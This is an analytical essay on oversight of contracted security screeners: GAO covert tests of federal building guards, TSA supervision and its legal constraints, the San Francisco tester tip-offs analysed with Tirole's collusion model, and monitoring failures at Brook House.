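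FPS was poorly equipped to discover these problems. Its database was unreliable, and five of the six regions that GAO visited relied on the companies to report whether their guards had the right training and certificates. One FPS inspector asked a guard whether his certifications were current but never looked at them. In 2007 FPS learned of the alleged falsification of training records at one company only because an employee came forward. FPS alleged that company officials had given a guard first-aid and resuscitation certificates in exchange for a $100 bribe. Six years later, officials at another company told GAO that FPS asked the company to choose which files FPS would review.

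Poor records also made it harder to discipline guards. At one building, a mother placed her baby's carrier on an X-ray machine while she looked for her identification. The guard was not paying attention, somebody had disabled the machine's safety features, and the baby went through. FPS investigated and dismissed the guard, who then sued over the lack of X-ray training. An FPS official told GAO that the guard won because FPS could not produce any record of the training.

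FPS also made little use of its formal powers over the companies. It took no enforcement action against the seven whose guards had expired certifications, and it extended their contracts. All seven had received performance ratings of satisfactory or better. Hart and colleagues say in a footnote that lazy or unmotivated politicians may fail to supervise contractors or enforce important provisions. They count this as a reason to avoid contracting, because the government locks itself into the bad arrangement.

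### The covert tests of 2009 and 2024

GAO tested the guards in April and May 2009. Its investigators chose ten buildings in four cities and tried to carry in the components of a homemade bomb, with the explosive weakened for safety. Each building had more than 450 employees and many visitors. The investigators got the components into all ten, assembled the device in a restroom and walked around the offices with it in a briefcase. GAO had planned more tests but stopped after this result.

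The guards failed at all eight buildings that had guards at the entrance. The other two had none, so "ten out of ten" slightly overstates the guards' failures. FPS later explained that it had moved those two buildings to a lower security level. At three checkpoints, according to the investigators, the guard was looking away from the X-ray screen while parts of the bomb passed through the machine. At another, a guard questioned an item in the briefcase but then let it pass. GAO has kept secret what the components were and how they were concealed, so an outsider cannot judge how difficult they were to spot.

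FPS then ran 53 tests of its own with guns, knives and fake bombs, and guards missed the items in 35 of them. GAO accompanied FPS on some of these tests. In August 2009 a guard failed to notice a fake gun and a knife on the X-ray screen. In another test at the same building, the metal detector and a hand-held wand both reacted to a knife hidden on an FPS officer, but the guard could not find it and the officer got in. Only two of the building's 11 guards had received the required training on the equipment. At a different building that November, guards identified a fake gun, but while they were all watching the man who brought it, a second inspector walked past them with two knives.

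GAO's tests in early 2024 used more ordinary items. Investigators visited 14 buildings in six regions carrying a bag that contained a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Guards missed the item in 13 of 27 tests, so the common description of failure in about half is accurate. GAO did not choose the buildings at random. Even if it had, 13 misses in 27 tests would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 31 to 66 per cent.

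FPS's own tests make the result more convincing. GAO reviewed 529 of them from fiscal years 2020 to 2023, excluded 41 with inadequate descriptions, and found that guards had missed the prohibited item in about half of the remaining 488. These figures do not show that guards had improved since 2009, because the items were different. FPS data show that guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items over the same four years, but nobody knows how many they missed.

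### The agency's reply and the position in 2026

When GAO (2024) first reported the results to Congress, FPS said that it was increasing training and looking for common causes of failure. DHS was more defensive about a separate audit by its inspector general later that year. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024), the department objected that deficient post visits made up less than 1 per cent of all FPS visits. If this means that inspectors found something wrong on fewer than one visit in a hundred, it is hard to reconcile with guards missing about half of the items in covert tests. Checking a guard's uniform and certificates may not reveal whether the guard would miss a knife.

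In its 2025 report, GAO recommended that FPS improve its test data, analyse them regularly, and make sure that guards who fail receive training that addresses the cause of the failure. It also recommended that DHS decide whether to repair or replace the Post Tracking System, the software meant to show which guards are on duty and whether they are qualified. DHS agreed to all four recommendations, but GAO's recommendations page still listed them as open in May 2026. FPS had sent a memo promising to document, analyse and track its test results, but it did not explain who would analyse them or how. The documents it sent about corrective training dealt with its own inspectors and contained no guidance for the companies.

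Congress has considered requiring some of these changes. Government Executive (2025) reported that the House voted 402–0 for a bill that would require FPS to standardise its covert-test data and require companies to retrain guards who fail. A Senate version followed in November 2025 but had not advanced by April 2026, according to congress.wiki's *POST Act of 2025*.

### Training, records or use on the job

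Training was clearly deficient in 2009, since many guards had never taken the course on the equipment they were using. But better training would not necessarily have helped the guards who were looking away from the screen. The August test shows how hard it is to tell whether guards failed from lack of training or from inattention. Most guards at that building were untrained, including, according to FPS, those who failed, but GAO gives no results for trained guards facing the same test.

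By 2024 the cause of failures was even less clear. FPS recorded "human factor" as the reason in more than 80 per cent of the cases GAO reviewed, but some of the accompanying descriptions pointed to faulty equipment or to guards who had not done a second search properly. FPS officials agreed that the label was too broad to show how to prevent further failures.

The retraining also varied. Some guards who had missed a fake bomb were trained on explosives, some had to repeat the whole course on prohibited items, and others received unrelated instruction on screening sensitive areas of the body. FPS had generally let the companies choose the training, and a company could put a guard into any suitable course it had already scheduled. This is the kind of saving Hart and colleagues describe, because the company met its obligation while the government bore the risk that the guard had learned little.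 Since August 2023, FPS officials have had to approve each company's plan for correcting a failure.

Another company's conduct fits the other half of the model. It gave guards on some of its other contracts 12 extra hours of practice with scenarios such as an active shooter, but not its FPS guards, because FPS did not require it. The company evidently knew how to improve the service but had little reason to do so without payment.

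The case is still weak evidence against contracting in general, because FPS was responsible for the most obvious gap in the guards' training. A largely public workforce has also done badly in covert tests. Government Executive (2026) reported on GAO's tests at medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more than 4,300 police and other security staff of its own and roughly 800 contract guards. In 25 of 26 tests, employees did not notice or respond to an investigator who appeared to be drinking alcohol in a waiting room. Investigators also entered non-public areas at eight of 16 facilities. These tests did not involve bag searches, so they cannot show whether public employees would have found more of the batons and knives.

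FPS could learn more from the tests it already runs by linking each one to the guard's training record. If guards who had completed the X-ray course missed nearly as many items as those who had not, either the course would need changing or the main problem would be supervision and attention. A large difference would strengthen the case for training everyone, although FPS would have to allow for differences in the guards' experience and in the buildings where they worked. The records were not good enough for this in 2024, when FPS officials could not use the Post Tracking System to identify the guards on duty during GAO's tests or their qualifications. The system had failed 782 of 1,487 required tasks in an assessment two years earlier. FPS said it had since fixed most of the problems but gave GAO no supporting documents, and in May 2026 DHS was still deciding whether to repair or replace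 the system.

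## Who may give a contracted screener an order

A trained screener still needs someone to assign a lane, explain a new rule and point out mistakes. At an airport with federal screeners, TSA officials do all of this. At an SPP airport, they share the work with a private company, and American law gives them some reasons to limit their direct dealings with the company's staff.

### From headquarters to the checkpoint

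If TSA headquarters decides that screeners must swab more passengers' hands for traces of explosives, it changes the standard operating procedures for both federal and contracted screeners. GAO explained in 2012 that the FSD directly supervises and controls the workforce at airports with federal screeners, so the order reaches those screeners entirely through TSA's own chain of command.

At an SPP airport the FSD does not manage the workforce, so the FSD tells the company's managers about the new rule, and they must put it into effect. They decide who swabs on each shift and whether to bring in more people. A screener may therefore carry out a federal order without hearing it from a federal official.

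An order that needs extra staff may also require a change to the contract. In its 2008 answers to airports' questions, TSA said it would modify a company's contract if passenger growth made this necessary. TSA can order a large increase in swabbing immediately, but it might well have to negotiate a similar change to pay for the extra staff.

TSA uses a formula to work out how many screeners a federally staffed airport needs, including cover for training, holidays and sickness. It gives the result to companies bidding for an SPP contract as a guide, but each company proposes its own number. The company also has more say over hours. At Punta Gorda, the airport's chief operating officer, Ray Laroche, told Airport Improvement that TSA used to close the checkpoint at a fixed time even when flights were late, so some passengers missed them. He said that contractors keep a small crew on duty until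 everyone has left. In 2012 an airport operator made a similar complaint to GAO, saying that federal screeners, unlike contracted ones, could not work split shifts. TSA disputed this, saying that FSDs could schedule split shifts when operations required them, and that all of the smallest airports did so.

Leaving staffing to the company may improve supervision. One FSD told GAO that with less personnel work, FSDs could concentrate on whether screeners were following the procedures. But an FSD who does not manage the staff may know less about them. In 2012 the companies reported their own figures on staff turnover, absences and injuries, and TSA did not check them. If a lane kept opening late, the FSD might have had to rely on the company's explanation.

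At San Francisco, TSA speaks to the screeners more directly. Eva Cheong, who manages the airport's services, told Airport Improvement that TSA briefs Covenant's screening staff three times a day on expected busy periods, staffing and problems. These briefings probably reduce the chance that an instruction gets lost or altered on its way through the company. But close cooperation also carries a risk, since officials at San Francisco once warned screeners about covert tests.

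### What a technical monitor can see

In federal contracting, a technical monitor like the one who makes daily checks at Punta Gorda generally watches the work and reports to the official who administers the contract, but cannot change the contract's terms. The monitor therefore mainly gives TSA an account of the work that does not come from the company, which TSA can use in its monthly reviews.

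How much the monitor learns depends on how much of the work one person can watch. Punta Gorda served about 2.3 million passengers in 2025. If half of them were departing, screeners handled roughly 3,150 people a day, and a monitor who followed 100 of them through the checkpoint would see about 3 per cent. If those 100 were a random sample and screeners skipped a step for one passenger in 50, the monitor would have about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one lapse that day. If they skipped it for one in 1,000, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

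A daily audit will therefore usually catch a shortcut that has become routine but miss an occasional lapse. The calculation also assumes that screeners behave normally while the monitor is there. They may well take more care when they can see a TSA official watching, which would make their work look better than it is. At San Francisco, where about 67,000 passengers a day pass through six checkpoints, a single monitor would see a much smaller share.

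A monitor who notices a screener skipping a swab could correct the screener directly or find the company's supervisor. Correcting the screener directly is faster, which matters because the passenger may be about to walk away. Going through the supervisor respects the company's position as the employer, and officials have some reason to protect that position under federal procurement law.

### Why closer supervision can be a legal problem

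Most federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under the FAR, agencies may not award personal services contracts unless a statute specifically authorises them. These contracts create what amounts to an employment relationship between the government and a contractor's staff. Without the restriction, agencies could use them to avoid the laws that normally require the government to hire its employees through the civil service.

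Under *37.104 Personal services contracts* (2026), the section of the FAR in force in March 2026, the main test is whether the government will exercise "relatively continuous supervision and control" over the contractor's staff. The contract's wording alone does not settle this, because officials can also create an employment relationship by how they run the contract. Occasional unauthorized supervision of one employee out of many may not matter, but continuous supervision of a large number counts heavily toward finding such a relationship.

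The section lists six signs of a personal services contract, and TSA's arrangement at SPP airports shows most of them. There is direct evidence on equipment from Kansas City. *Unions and National Security*, Martin's article opposing collective bargaining for private screeners, reports that TSA supplied and repaired the machines there.

| Sign in the FAR | At an SPP airport |
|---|---|
| The contractor's staff work on site | Arguably, since they work at a checkpoint under TSA oversight, though not usually in a TSA building |
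| The government supplies the main tools and equipment | Yes, at least at Kansas City |
| The work contributes directly to the agency's mission | Yes |
| Civil servants do comparable work in the same or a similar agency | Yes, at most US airports |
| The need will probably last more than a year | Yes, and San Francisco has used contracted screeners since 2002 |
| The work requires government direction or supervision, for example to keep control of the function | Yes, and Congress required federal supervisors |

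The signs are only a guide, and TSA has a good answer on the key question because the company manages the screeners. The FAR also allows an agency to order a specific service and reject the result without becoming the workers' employer. Rejection works well for something like a repaired engine, which the agency can return. But TSA cannot correct a bad search once the passenger has boarded, so its officials have more reason to step in during screening.

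In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole FAR, and the new model text for service contracts, *FAR Overhaul*, drops the six signs. Under the new text, a personal services contract exists when the government supervises or controls a contractor's employees "as if they were Government employees", or appears to do so. Relatively continuous supervision of several people is still a frequent indicator, but ordering and reviewing specific work is not enough by itself.

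Contracted screeners' appearance could be awkward for TSA because, under the new text, agencies are to avoid making contractors' staff look like government employees unless a statute provides otherwise. James Parish, Punta Gorda's chief executive, told Airport Improvement that passengers often compliment "how great our TSA is" because they cannot tell contracted screeners from TSA employees.

Elsewhere, the new text requires agencies to assign enough qualified employees to actively oversee contractors whose work supports a function that only the government may perform, or could grow into one. It also requires performance-based contracts to describe the result the government wants rather than how to achieve it, whereas TSA's procedures specify exactly how screeners must work. But the preference for these contracts applies only as far as practicable, and TSA could reasonably argue that a description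 of results would be a poor way to specify a bag search.

The rewrite is not yet final. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a proposed rule that includes Part 37, which covers service contracts. According to a law firm's summary, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the government published its first set of proposals on 23 June and a second on 18 September, with more to come. Meanwhile, agencies have been adopting the model text through temporary instructions called deviations. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS RFO Deviation Part 5* (2025), for example, applied the new version of another part to all the department's procurements from 3 November 2025. If the department did the same for Part 37, TSA's contracting staff are already using the shorter test, although the older section with the six signs was still in the published regulation in March 2026.

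A Department of Homeland Security rule (2006) applied the FAR to every part of the department except TSA, which remained exempt through 22 June 2008 (Department of Homeland Security, 2008). The pilot and the first SPP contracts came before the FAR applied to TSA, so the FAR's ban on personal services contracts cannot be why TSA originally left workforce management to the companies, although TSA may have had a similar policy of its own.

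Since then the ban has applied, except to contracts that a statute authorises. TSA could argue that when Congress required federal supervisors at SPP airports, it authorised as much supervision as the job requires. A critic could reply that overseeing a company's work is different from managing its staff, and that the statute doesn't mention personal services. TSA's argument seems stronger when an official stops a screener from skipping a search, and the critic's when an official takes over the shift schedule. The law probably lets TSA correct a mistake on the spot, but it still gives a cautious official a reason to go through the company's managers. It is hard to know how often that happens.

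### When the government is liable for a contractor's negligence

The same supervision can matter when a screener injures a passenger. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes contractors. Courts use two Supreme Court decisions to distinguish employees from contractors.

*Logue v. United States* (1973) concerned a federal prisoner who killed himself in a Texas county jail. The jail held federal prisoners under a contract that required it to follow the Federal Bureau of Prisons' rules and let federal officials inspect it. The Court held that the jail's staff were not federal employees, because the contract let the government set rules and inspect but gave it no authority to supervise the staff's detailed physical performance of the work.

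A deputy US marshal had also helped arrange the prisoner's custody, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether his own negligence made the government liable. The ruling on the jail's staff therefore did not protect the government from liability for a federal official's mistakes.

The Court applied the same test in *United States v. Orleans* (1976), which followed a car accident on a recreational outing run by a community organisation in Ohio. The organisation depended on federal money and had to comply with extensive federal regulations. The Court said neither fact made it part of the government. That depended on whether the government supervised its day-to-day operations, which it did not.

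These decisions suggest that neither TSA's written procedures, however detailed, nor a technical monitor who only inspects and reports would make contracted screeners federal employees under the Act. The FSD's role is harder to classify. GAO described FSDs as giving "day-to-day operational direction" for security at all their airports, which sounds close to the supervision the Court sought in *Orleans*. But the company manages the screeners, and a passenger who sued TSA over a rough pat-down would probably need to show that federal officials controlled how the screener carried it out.

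TSA's view that searches by private screeners must satisfy the Fourth Amendment is consistent with this, because a screener can act for the government under the Constitution while remaining a contractor under the Tort Claims Act. A passenger would have constitutional protection against an unreasonable search, but would generally have to seek compensation from the company for ordinary negligence.

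Liability gives the government another reason to be careful about how it supervises screeners. The more its officials direct the physical work, the easier it is to argue that the screeners are federal employees. An official on site may also make a mistake for which the government is liable. Neither risk is a good reason to stop watching, since a missed bomb would do far more damage than a lawsuit, but both may influence how officials write contracts.

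### Who is the employer under labour law

In American labour law, the question of control serves a different purpose, deciding who must bargain with a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees unions in private companies, took up the question of contracted screeners at Kansas City, where the company Firstline did the screening.

A security guards' union asked to represent about 400 of Firstline's screeners. The screeners voted on 23 June 2005, but nobody counted the ballots until the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had dealt with the company's objections. The NLRB's *Notice and Invitation to File Briefs* (2005) asked whether the Board had jurisdiction over private airport screeners and, if so, whether to exercise it.

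The main obstacle was a January 2003 memorandum by James Loy, then the head of TSA, which denied collective bargaining to people who carried out security screening. Martin thought the ban also covered the private screeners in the pilot, because the memorandum referred to "individuals" rather than federal employees and Loy knew about the private screeners. TSA disagreed, telling the Board that the statute behind the memorandum gave it power over the employment terms of its own screeners only.

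The Board accepted TSA's interpretation and ruled 4–1 that Firstline's screeners could organise, according to the NLRB (2006). The majority also rejected the argument that bargaining would endanger national security, noting that the Board had protected defence workers for more than 60 years in war and peace. The dissenter, Peter Kirsanow, agreed that no statute prevented the Board from hearing the case, but he would have declined it because federal and private screeners did indistinguishable work, and the official responsible for airport security had found that work incompatible with bargaining. The NLRB's *Firstline Transportation Security, Inc* (2007) records that the screeners later voted 228 to 129 for the union.

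Martin had also argued that Firstline controlled too little to bargain over. TSA set a pay range for the screeners, approved applicants before Firstline could hire them and supervised their work. The Board would have taken this argument seriously between 1979 and 1995, when it declined cases in which the government's control left a contractor unable to bargain effectively. It later focused that test on whether the contractor had the final say over wages and fringe benefits. In 1995 it abandoned the test and left companies and unions to find out what they could negotiate.

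Even under the old test, Martin's conclusion would have been doubtful. A pay range leaves the company some choice, and TSA said in 2008 that companies could vary the health and other benefits they offered. More recently, Covenant has paid incentives to screeners at San Francisco who do not call in sick during holidays or the Super Bowl. A union could bargain over pay within the range, benefits and incentives, as well as shifts and discipline.

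The Firstline decision did not settle whether TSA was a second employer of the screeners. Two organisations are joint employers under labour law if both control the same workers' employment, and the standard has changed several times. The current rule took effect on 27 February 2026, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. It restored a 2020 standard after a court struck down a broader one from 2023. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the Board called the change "ministerial". A union is challenging the 2020 standard in a federal appeals court.

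Under this rule, an organisation is a joint employer only if it has and uses "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential part of the job. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) list wages, hours, hiring, discipline, supervision and direction among these essential parts. Because the control must be used, the rule comes close to distinguishing formal from substantive control. A client company that reserves the right to discipline a contractor's staff but never uses it would not qualify on that basis, although the unused right would have counted under the 2023 rule.

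TSA cannot be a joint employer under the National Labor Relations Act, however much control it has, because the Act excludes the United States from its definition of an employer. If TSA were a private client, it might well be a joint employer under the current rule. The rule treats instructing another company's employees in how to do their work as direct control over supervision, but makes an exception for routine instructions about what to do, where or when. TSA decides how screeners search a bag. The argument for joint employment would be stronger if TSA officials instructed screeners directly than if the company's managers passed the instructions on.

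### One arrangement under different tests

The table sets aside that exclusion and treats TSA as if it were a private client under the joint-employer rule. Its answers are only likely, because none of the decisions above applied all three tests to an airport.

| What TSA does | Personal services contract? | Federal liability for screeners? | Joint employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes detailed procedures | Not by itself | Not by itself | Possibly, if TSA instructs the screeners directly |
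| Supplies the machines | One of the six older signs | Not by itself | Probably not |
| Has a monitor watch and report | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sets a range for pay | Not one of the six signs | Not by itself | Possibly, though the company chooses the exact rate |
| Tells many screeners how to work throughout the day | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |

The tests give different answers because they protect different interests. The personal services rule protects civil service hiring, the liability test limits what taxpayers must pay for, and the joint-employer rule identifies who can negotiate over working conditions. None of them covers whether the government would find out about a skipped search. A government that is only a client could know more about the screeners' work than one that is their employer in every legal sense.

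By watching and reporting, a technical monitor can add a good deal to substantive control without making TSA look much like an employer under any of the tests. The legal risk increases when the monitor starts running the shift. TSA can therefore learn more about the work with little legal risk, but it may have to rely on the company to act quickly on what it learns.

### Delegated powers in Germany

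Germany's Aviation Security Act treats passenger screening as a task of the state, and the Federal Police are responsible for it at most large airports. Many screeners work for private companies but use public powers that the state delegates to them. The police can supervise how a screener uses those powers without becoming the screener's employer. The state is also generally liable for harm that people with delegated powers cause in their official work, so avoiding direct control of screeners would protect it from liability less than it would in the United States.

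On 1 January 2023, Frankfurt Airport's operator, Fraport, took over organising passenger screening from the Federal Police. Fraport now hires the screening companies, plans how many staff each checkpoint needs and buys the equipment. The police still supervise the screening and keep overall responsibility for aviation security.

This puts an airport business between the government and the screening companies, somewhat as airlines stood between them in the United States before 2001. Like the airlines, Fraport wants short queues and on-time departures. Unlike the FAA, which mostly regulated from outside, the German police kept their authority over the screening itself. But Fraport now makes the staffing decisions, so the police need their own information about whether a checkpoint has enough people to search bags properly.

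## When on-site supervisors fail to supervise

TSA has federal supervisors at every SPP airport, so it should not have to rely on a screening company's account of what happens in the lanes. At San Francisco, the supervisors were in place and could see the checkpoints clearly, but for about nine months TSA officials and the company's managers used that view to help screeners pass covert tests.

### The warnings at San Francisco

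According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), the practice grew out of two events in February 2003. On 6 February a security breach forced the evacuation of the airport's largest terminal, affecting more than 40 flights at an estimated cost of $800,000. On 26 February a local news team ran its own unauthorised tests at the checkpoints.

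The deputy FSD then introduced a routine in which officials told the screening control centre when covert testing began, and the control centre told the checkpoint supervisors. Covenant's staff watched the surveillance cameras at the control centre, and TSA's local managers also wanted those cameras trained on the testers. They said this was for breach control, so that the control centre could follow anyone who got past a checkpoint and direct an immediate response.

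This aim was sensible after an $800,000 evacuation, but it did not require telling screeners which passenger to look out for. From August 2003, control centre staff did so by following testers on camera and on foot, then giving checkpoints each tester's description and location before the tester arrived. A screener who knows whom to search can pass a test without being good at screening, so the results could no longer show where the airport needed more training, staff or equipment.

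The Inspector General's office and TSA's internal affairs office ran a total of four rounds of tests at the airport from August 2003 to May 2004.

TSA's local managers denied telling anyone to broadcast descriptions, locations or test methods, and said that if this had happened, Covenant's employees had done it on their own. Covenant's officials and staff gave the inspectors evidence that a local TSA manager had given the orders orally. The inspectors did not name the manager or describe the evidence. They held the deputy FSD responsible only for the practice of announcing that testing had begun, although AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) later reported that TSA's second-in-command had orchestrated the tip-offs.

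Covenant's account seems more likely, because TSA's managers had already directed the cameras at the testers and offered only a denial about the rest. But Covenant had a contract to protect, and a spoken order is hard to prove. If TSA had sent the order in writing through the company's management, somebody would probably have objected sooner.

In May 2004 a Covenant employee in the control centre refused to pass on the descriptions of the testers and urged the company's managers to step in. The managers told their staff to stop immediately and got TSA's local managers to agree to stop as well. But until January 2005 the control centre still told checkpoint supervisors when testing had begun, without describing the testers. Three more rounds of tests took place in that time.

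Headquarters learned of the problem from a Covenant screener, who sent a letter of allegations to the company and TSA in November 2004. Two days after the letter arrived, Covenant's president wrote to the FSD about ending all activity that compromised the tests, which suggests that the May agreement had not fully settled the matter. TSA's internal affairs office investigated six of the screener's allegations, found some merit in two, and passed the case to the Inspector General in February 2005. That month the screener sued for wrongful dismissal.

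The Inspector General's office did not learn for about 18 months that its own August 2003 test might be worthless. Its report came out in October 2006, more than three years after the warnings began.

The deputy FSD introduced a modest remedy in January 2005, a protocol under which TSA would still tell the control centre when covert testing started, but the control centre could not tell the checkpoints. This keeps the benefit for breach control, but it relies on company staff to keep a secret from their colleagues. The inspectors also wanted TSA to adopt a policy on how airport managers and contractors should deal with covert testers. TSA replied that its rules on disclosing sensitive information already covered this, and the inspectors accepted that answer. They referred the conduct of TSA's local managers to their own investigators.

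The screener also alleged that TSA officials hid serious breaches by recording them as minor incidents, but the evidence for this was much weaker. TSA's internal affairs office had found five apparent breaches in an online journal that Covenant kept for its head office. The airport had entered none of them in TSA's national database. The inspectors decided that only one needed reporting, a case in which a screener had not finished a second search and staff had lost sight of the passenger. Two senior TSA officials had watched the video and recognised the breach, but nobody reported it. The local managers suggested that this was an administrative oversight, and the inspectors found no sign that it was intentional.

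TSA staff at the airport knew about the warnings and the unreported breach, but headquarters knew about neither. Anyone asking whether "the government" knows what contracted staff are doing should therefore ask which officials know, and whether those officials have a reason to keep it to themselves.

### Why a supervisor might side with the staff

In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal article 1986), Tirole added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. The result depends on the agent's effort and on conditions the principal cannot see, so a poor result may mean that the agent was lazy or that the job was hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of what the conditions were, and can hide that proof but cannot invent it.

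Suppose the job was easy and the agent did little. An honest report would expose the agent, who would be willing to pay the supervisor to claim to have found nothing. The principal sees a mediocre result and a blank report, and cannot tell whether the supervisor really found nothing. To prevent such a deal, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for an honest report as the agent would pay for silence. Tirole concluded that coalitions of this kind can considerably reduce communication within an organisation and the effort supervisors make.

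A simplified version shows what matters at a checkpoint. Suppose a report of bad screening would cost the company L. The company would give up as much as L to prevent the report, but a favour such as the promise of a job is worth only a fraction k of that to the supervisor. The supervisor also loses s when the failure comes out, because the airport's score affects the supervisor's own standing. On the other side, the government can pay a reward r for reporting the failure, and it can impose a penalty F if somebody else exposes the cover-up, which happens with probability q. The supervisor does at least as well by reporting if

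r + qF ≥ s + kL.

The shared score s and the chance of exposure q are additions to Tirole's model. The table uses L = $10,000, k = 0.5, s = $3,000 and F = $40,000. It gives the smallest reward that would keep the supervisor honest with no chance of exposure, and the smallest chance of exposure that would do so with no reward.

| Situation | Gain from hiding the failure | Reward needed | Chance of exposure needed |
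|---|---|---|---|
| The company offers a favour, and the supervisor has no stake in the score | $5,000 | $5,000 | 12.5% |
| The company offers nothing, and the supervisor shares the score | $3,000 | $3,000 | 7.5% |
| The company offers a favour, and the supervisor shares the score | $8,000 | $8,000 | 20% |

San Francisco most resembles the case in which the company offers nothing, since the inspectors described no payments or favours. A company doesn't need to bribe the FSD's office when a bad test result reflects on both of them. Clark Kent Ervin, the department's first Inspector General, similarly told Congress in *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin* (2007) that poor results embarrass TSA and its senior managers, and that people don't like to be embarrassed. Avoiding embarrassment is a plausible motive for what happened at San Francisco, but the inspectors did not establish a motive.

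Tirole's model also differs from the San Francisco case because its supervisor hides evidence already found, whereas the San Francisco managers stopped outside testers from finding it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor who accepts payment in advance to stop monitoring. This is closer because the evidence never exists, although the San Francisco managers interfered with other people's monitoring, not their own. This kind of collusion is worse for the government than a suppressed report because it leaves no file for an auditor to find later.

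The inequality suggests several remedies, each with a drawback. A reward for reporting failures works well if the evidence is hard to fake, such as a video of a missed search. If the evidence is only the supervisor's opinion that a search looked careless, supervisors may file unfair reports to earn the reward. The government can lower L by treating a single failure leniently, but the company then has less reason to screen well. It can lower k by moving supervisors between airports before they form close ties, though they then lose their local knowledge. Reducing s may have the smallest drawback. The government could do this by judging supervisors on whether their reports match what outside testers find, rather than on whether the screeners pass.

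Ervin recommended nearly the opposite. He wanted TSA to evaluate supervisors by how well they trained their teams and to fire those whose teams kept doing badly. That gives supervisors a strong reason to train their screeners, but also to warn them. If it raised s from $3,000 to $10,000, the required chance of exposure in the no-favour case would rise from 7.5 to 25 per cent. Ervin also wanted TSA to fire, and prosecutors to charge, anyone who tipped off screeners. If that raised F to $100,000, the required chance would fall to 10 per cent. His proposals could work together, but only if outsiders had a reasonable chance of discovering a warning. At San Francisco, they discovered nothing until a screener wrote to them.

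### A warning from TSA headquarters

The problem can occur without contracting. In April 2006 the Inspector General's office began covert tests at 14 airports. The tests mostly covered access controls that airlines and airport authorities ran, but they also included TSA's checkpoints. By 28 April the testers had visited Charleston and Savannah and were finishing at Jacksonville.

That afternoon TSA headquarters sent a message headed "Notice of Possible Security Test" to about 388 users of NetHub, its channel for communicating with airports. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), the message described the testers' methods and the appearance of one of them. It began as an alert among airline and airport security staff. The FSD at Minneapolis forwarded it to NetHub, where a manager sought approval from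 an assistant to the head of security operations before sending it on. The head of security operations had not approved it and recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it, including four at airports still due for testing.

TSA's head, Kip Hawley, told Congress in November 2007 that there had been "no tip off and no cheating". He said the person who sent the message had known nothing about the tests (Hawley, 2007, *Oral Testimony of Administrator Kip Hawley on Covert Testing*). TSA later added that the airport law enforcement community had spread the information first, and that the duty officer had worried about people posing as federal employees.

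The inspectors did not believe this explanation. They argued that if TSA had suspected impostors, it would have told the police, the Federal Bureau of Investigation or its own intelligence staff, and it told none of them. They concluded that TSA knew the message concerned authorised tests. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because a duty officer forwarding an alert in a hurry may not think of calling the police. The inspectors were also judging an interference with their own work.

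They had a much stronger case about what followed. The head of security operations, who knew that the Inspector General was testing airports, recalled the message without telling its readers why. Several other senior officials also knew of the message, including TSA's liaison to the testing team, but none of them told the testers. The testers still had 11 airports to visit and could have changed their methods or sent different people if anyone had warned them. Even if Hawley was right that nobody meant to tip off the screeners, TSA's silence did as much harm to the remaining tests as a deliberate warning to the same readers would have.

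The inspectors chose to keep giving FSDs advance notice of covert tests, partly as a courtesy and partly to avoid conflicts with airport operations. TSA's internal testers also notify people at the airport just before they begin, because a tester carrying a fake bomb could be hurt. These are good reasons to notify someone, but an FSD shares the airport's score, so notifying only the airport police would create less temptation to warn the screeners.

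### Monitors who did not look at Brook House

Government monitors mostly did not watch at Brook House, an immigration removal centre beside London's Gatwick Airport, whereas the officials at San Francisco watched closely and misused what they saw. The Brook House Inquiry's *Part D* records that the security company G4S ran the centre for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, from 2009 to 2020. In September 2017 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of staff mistreating detained people. The public inquiry held hearings in 2021 and 2022 and published its findings on 19 September 2023. The Home Office and G4S had blamed "a few bad apples", but the inquiry expressly rejected that explanation, according to the law firm DPG (2023).

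The Home Office had a compliance team at the centre with considerable formal control. G4S had to report its own failures against a list of performance measures, and each could lead to penalty points. The Home Office expected its team to spend seven hours a week monitoring the contract. The Brook House Inquiry's *The Home Office contract performance management* explains that in practice this mostly meant attending meetings. The team was understaffed and spent much of its time on other duties, such as serving immigration papers.

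The inquiry's account of self-harm shows how little the team learned. G4S was supposed to report an incident if it caused an injury that needed treatment and staff had failed to follow safety procedures. During the part of 2017 that the inquiry examined, detained people harmed themselves 60 times, and four of them needed treatment outside the centre. G4S reported no failures and paid no penalties. An officer admitted that in one emergency he took about two minutes to make a check he should have made immediately. He did not report the mistake, and witnesses from the Home Office and G4S disagreed about whether it would have counted as a failure.

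The Home Office suggested that the contract had set the test for failure too high. The inquiry answered that nobody could know, because the monitors had no adequate way to check whether staff had followed the procedures. The Home Office's area manager could not say whether 60 incidents was high or low, since he had nothing to compare it with. He accepted that G4S had a financial reason not to report its own failures, but said "we did rely on honesty and integrity from G4S".

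Monitoring of staff numbers was little better. The Home Office counted the total hours officers worked in each 24-hour period, which did not show where they were at any given time. One manager told the inquiry that every couple of months he had been the only manager covering four wings, when three or four managers should have been on duty during the day. Fines for understaffing over the whole period came to £2,205.75.

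Tirole's model explains less at Brook House than at San Francisco. The inquiry criticized the monitoring for too few staff and too much trust, but did not describe a bargain between the monitors and G4S. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal fits better, and that changes the remedy. Paying the Brook House monitors to report failures would have achieved little while they spent their seven hours in meetings. At San Francisco, hiring more officials might only have added people with a stake in the score.

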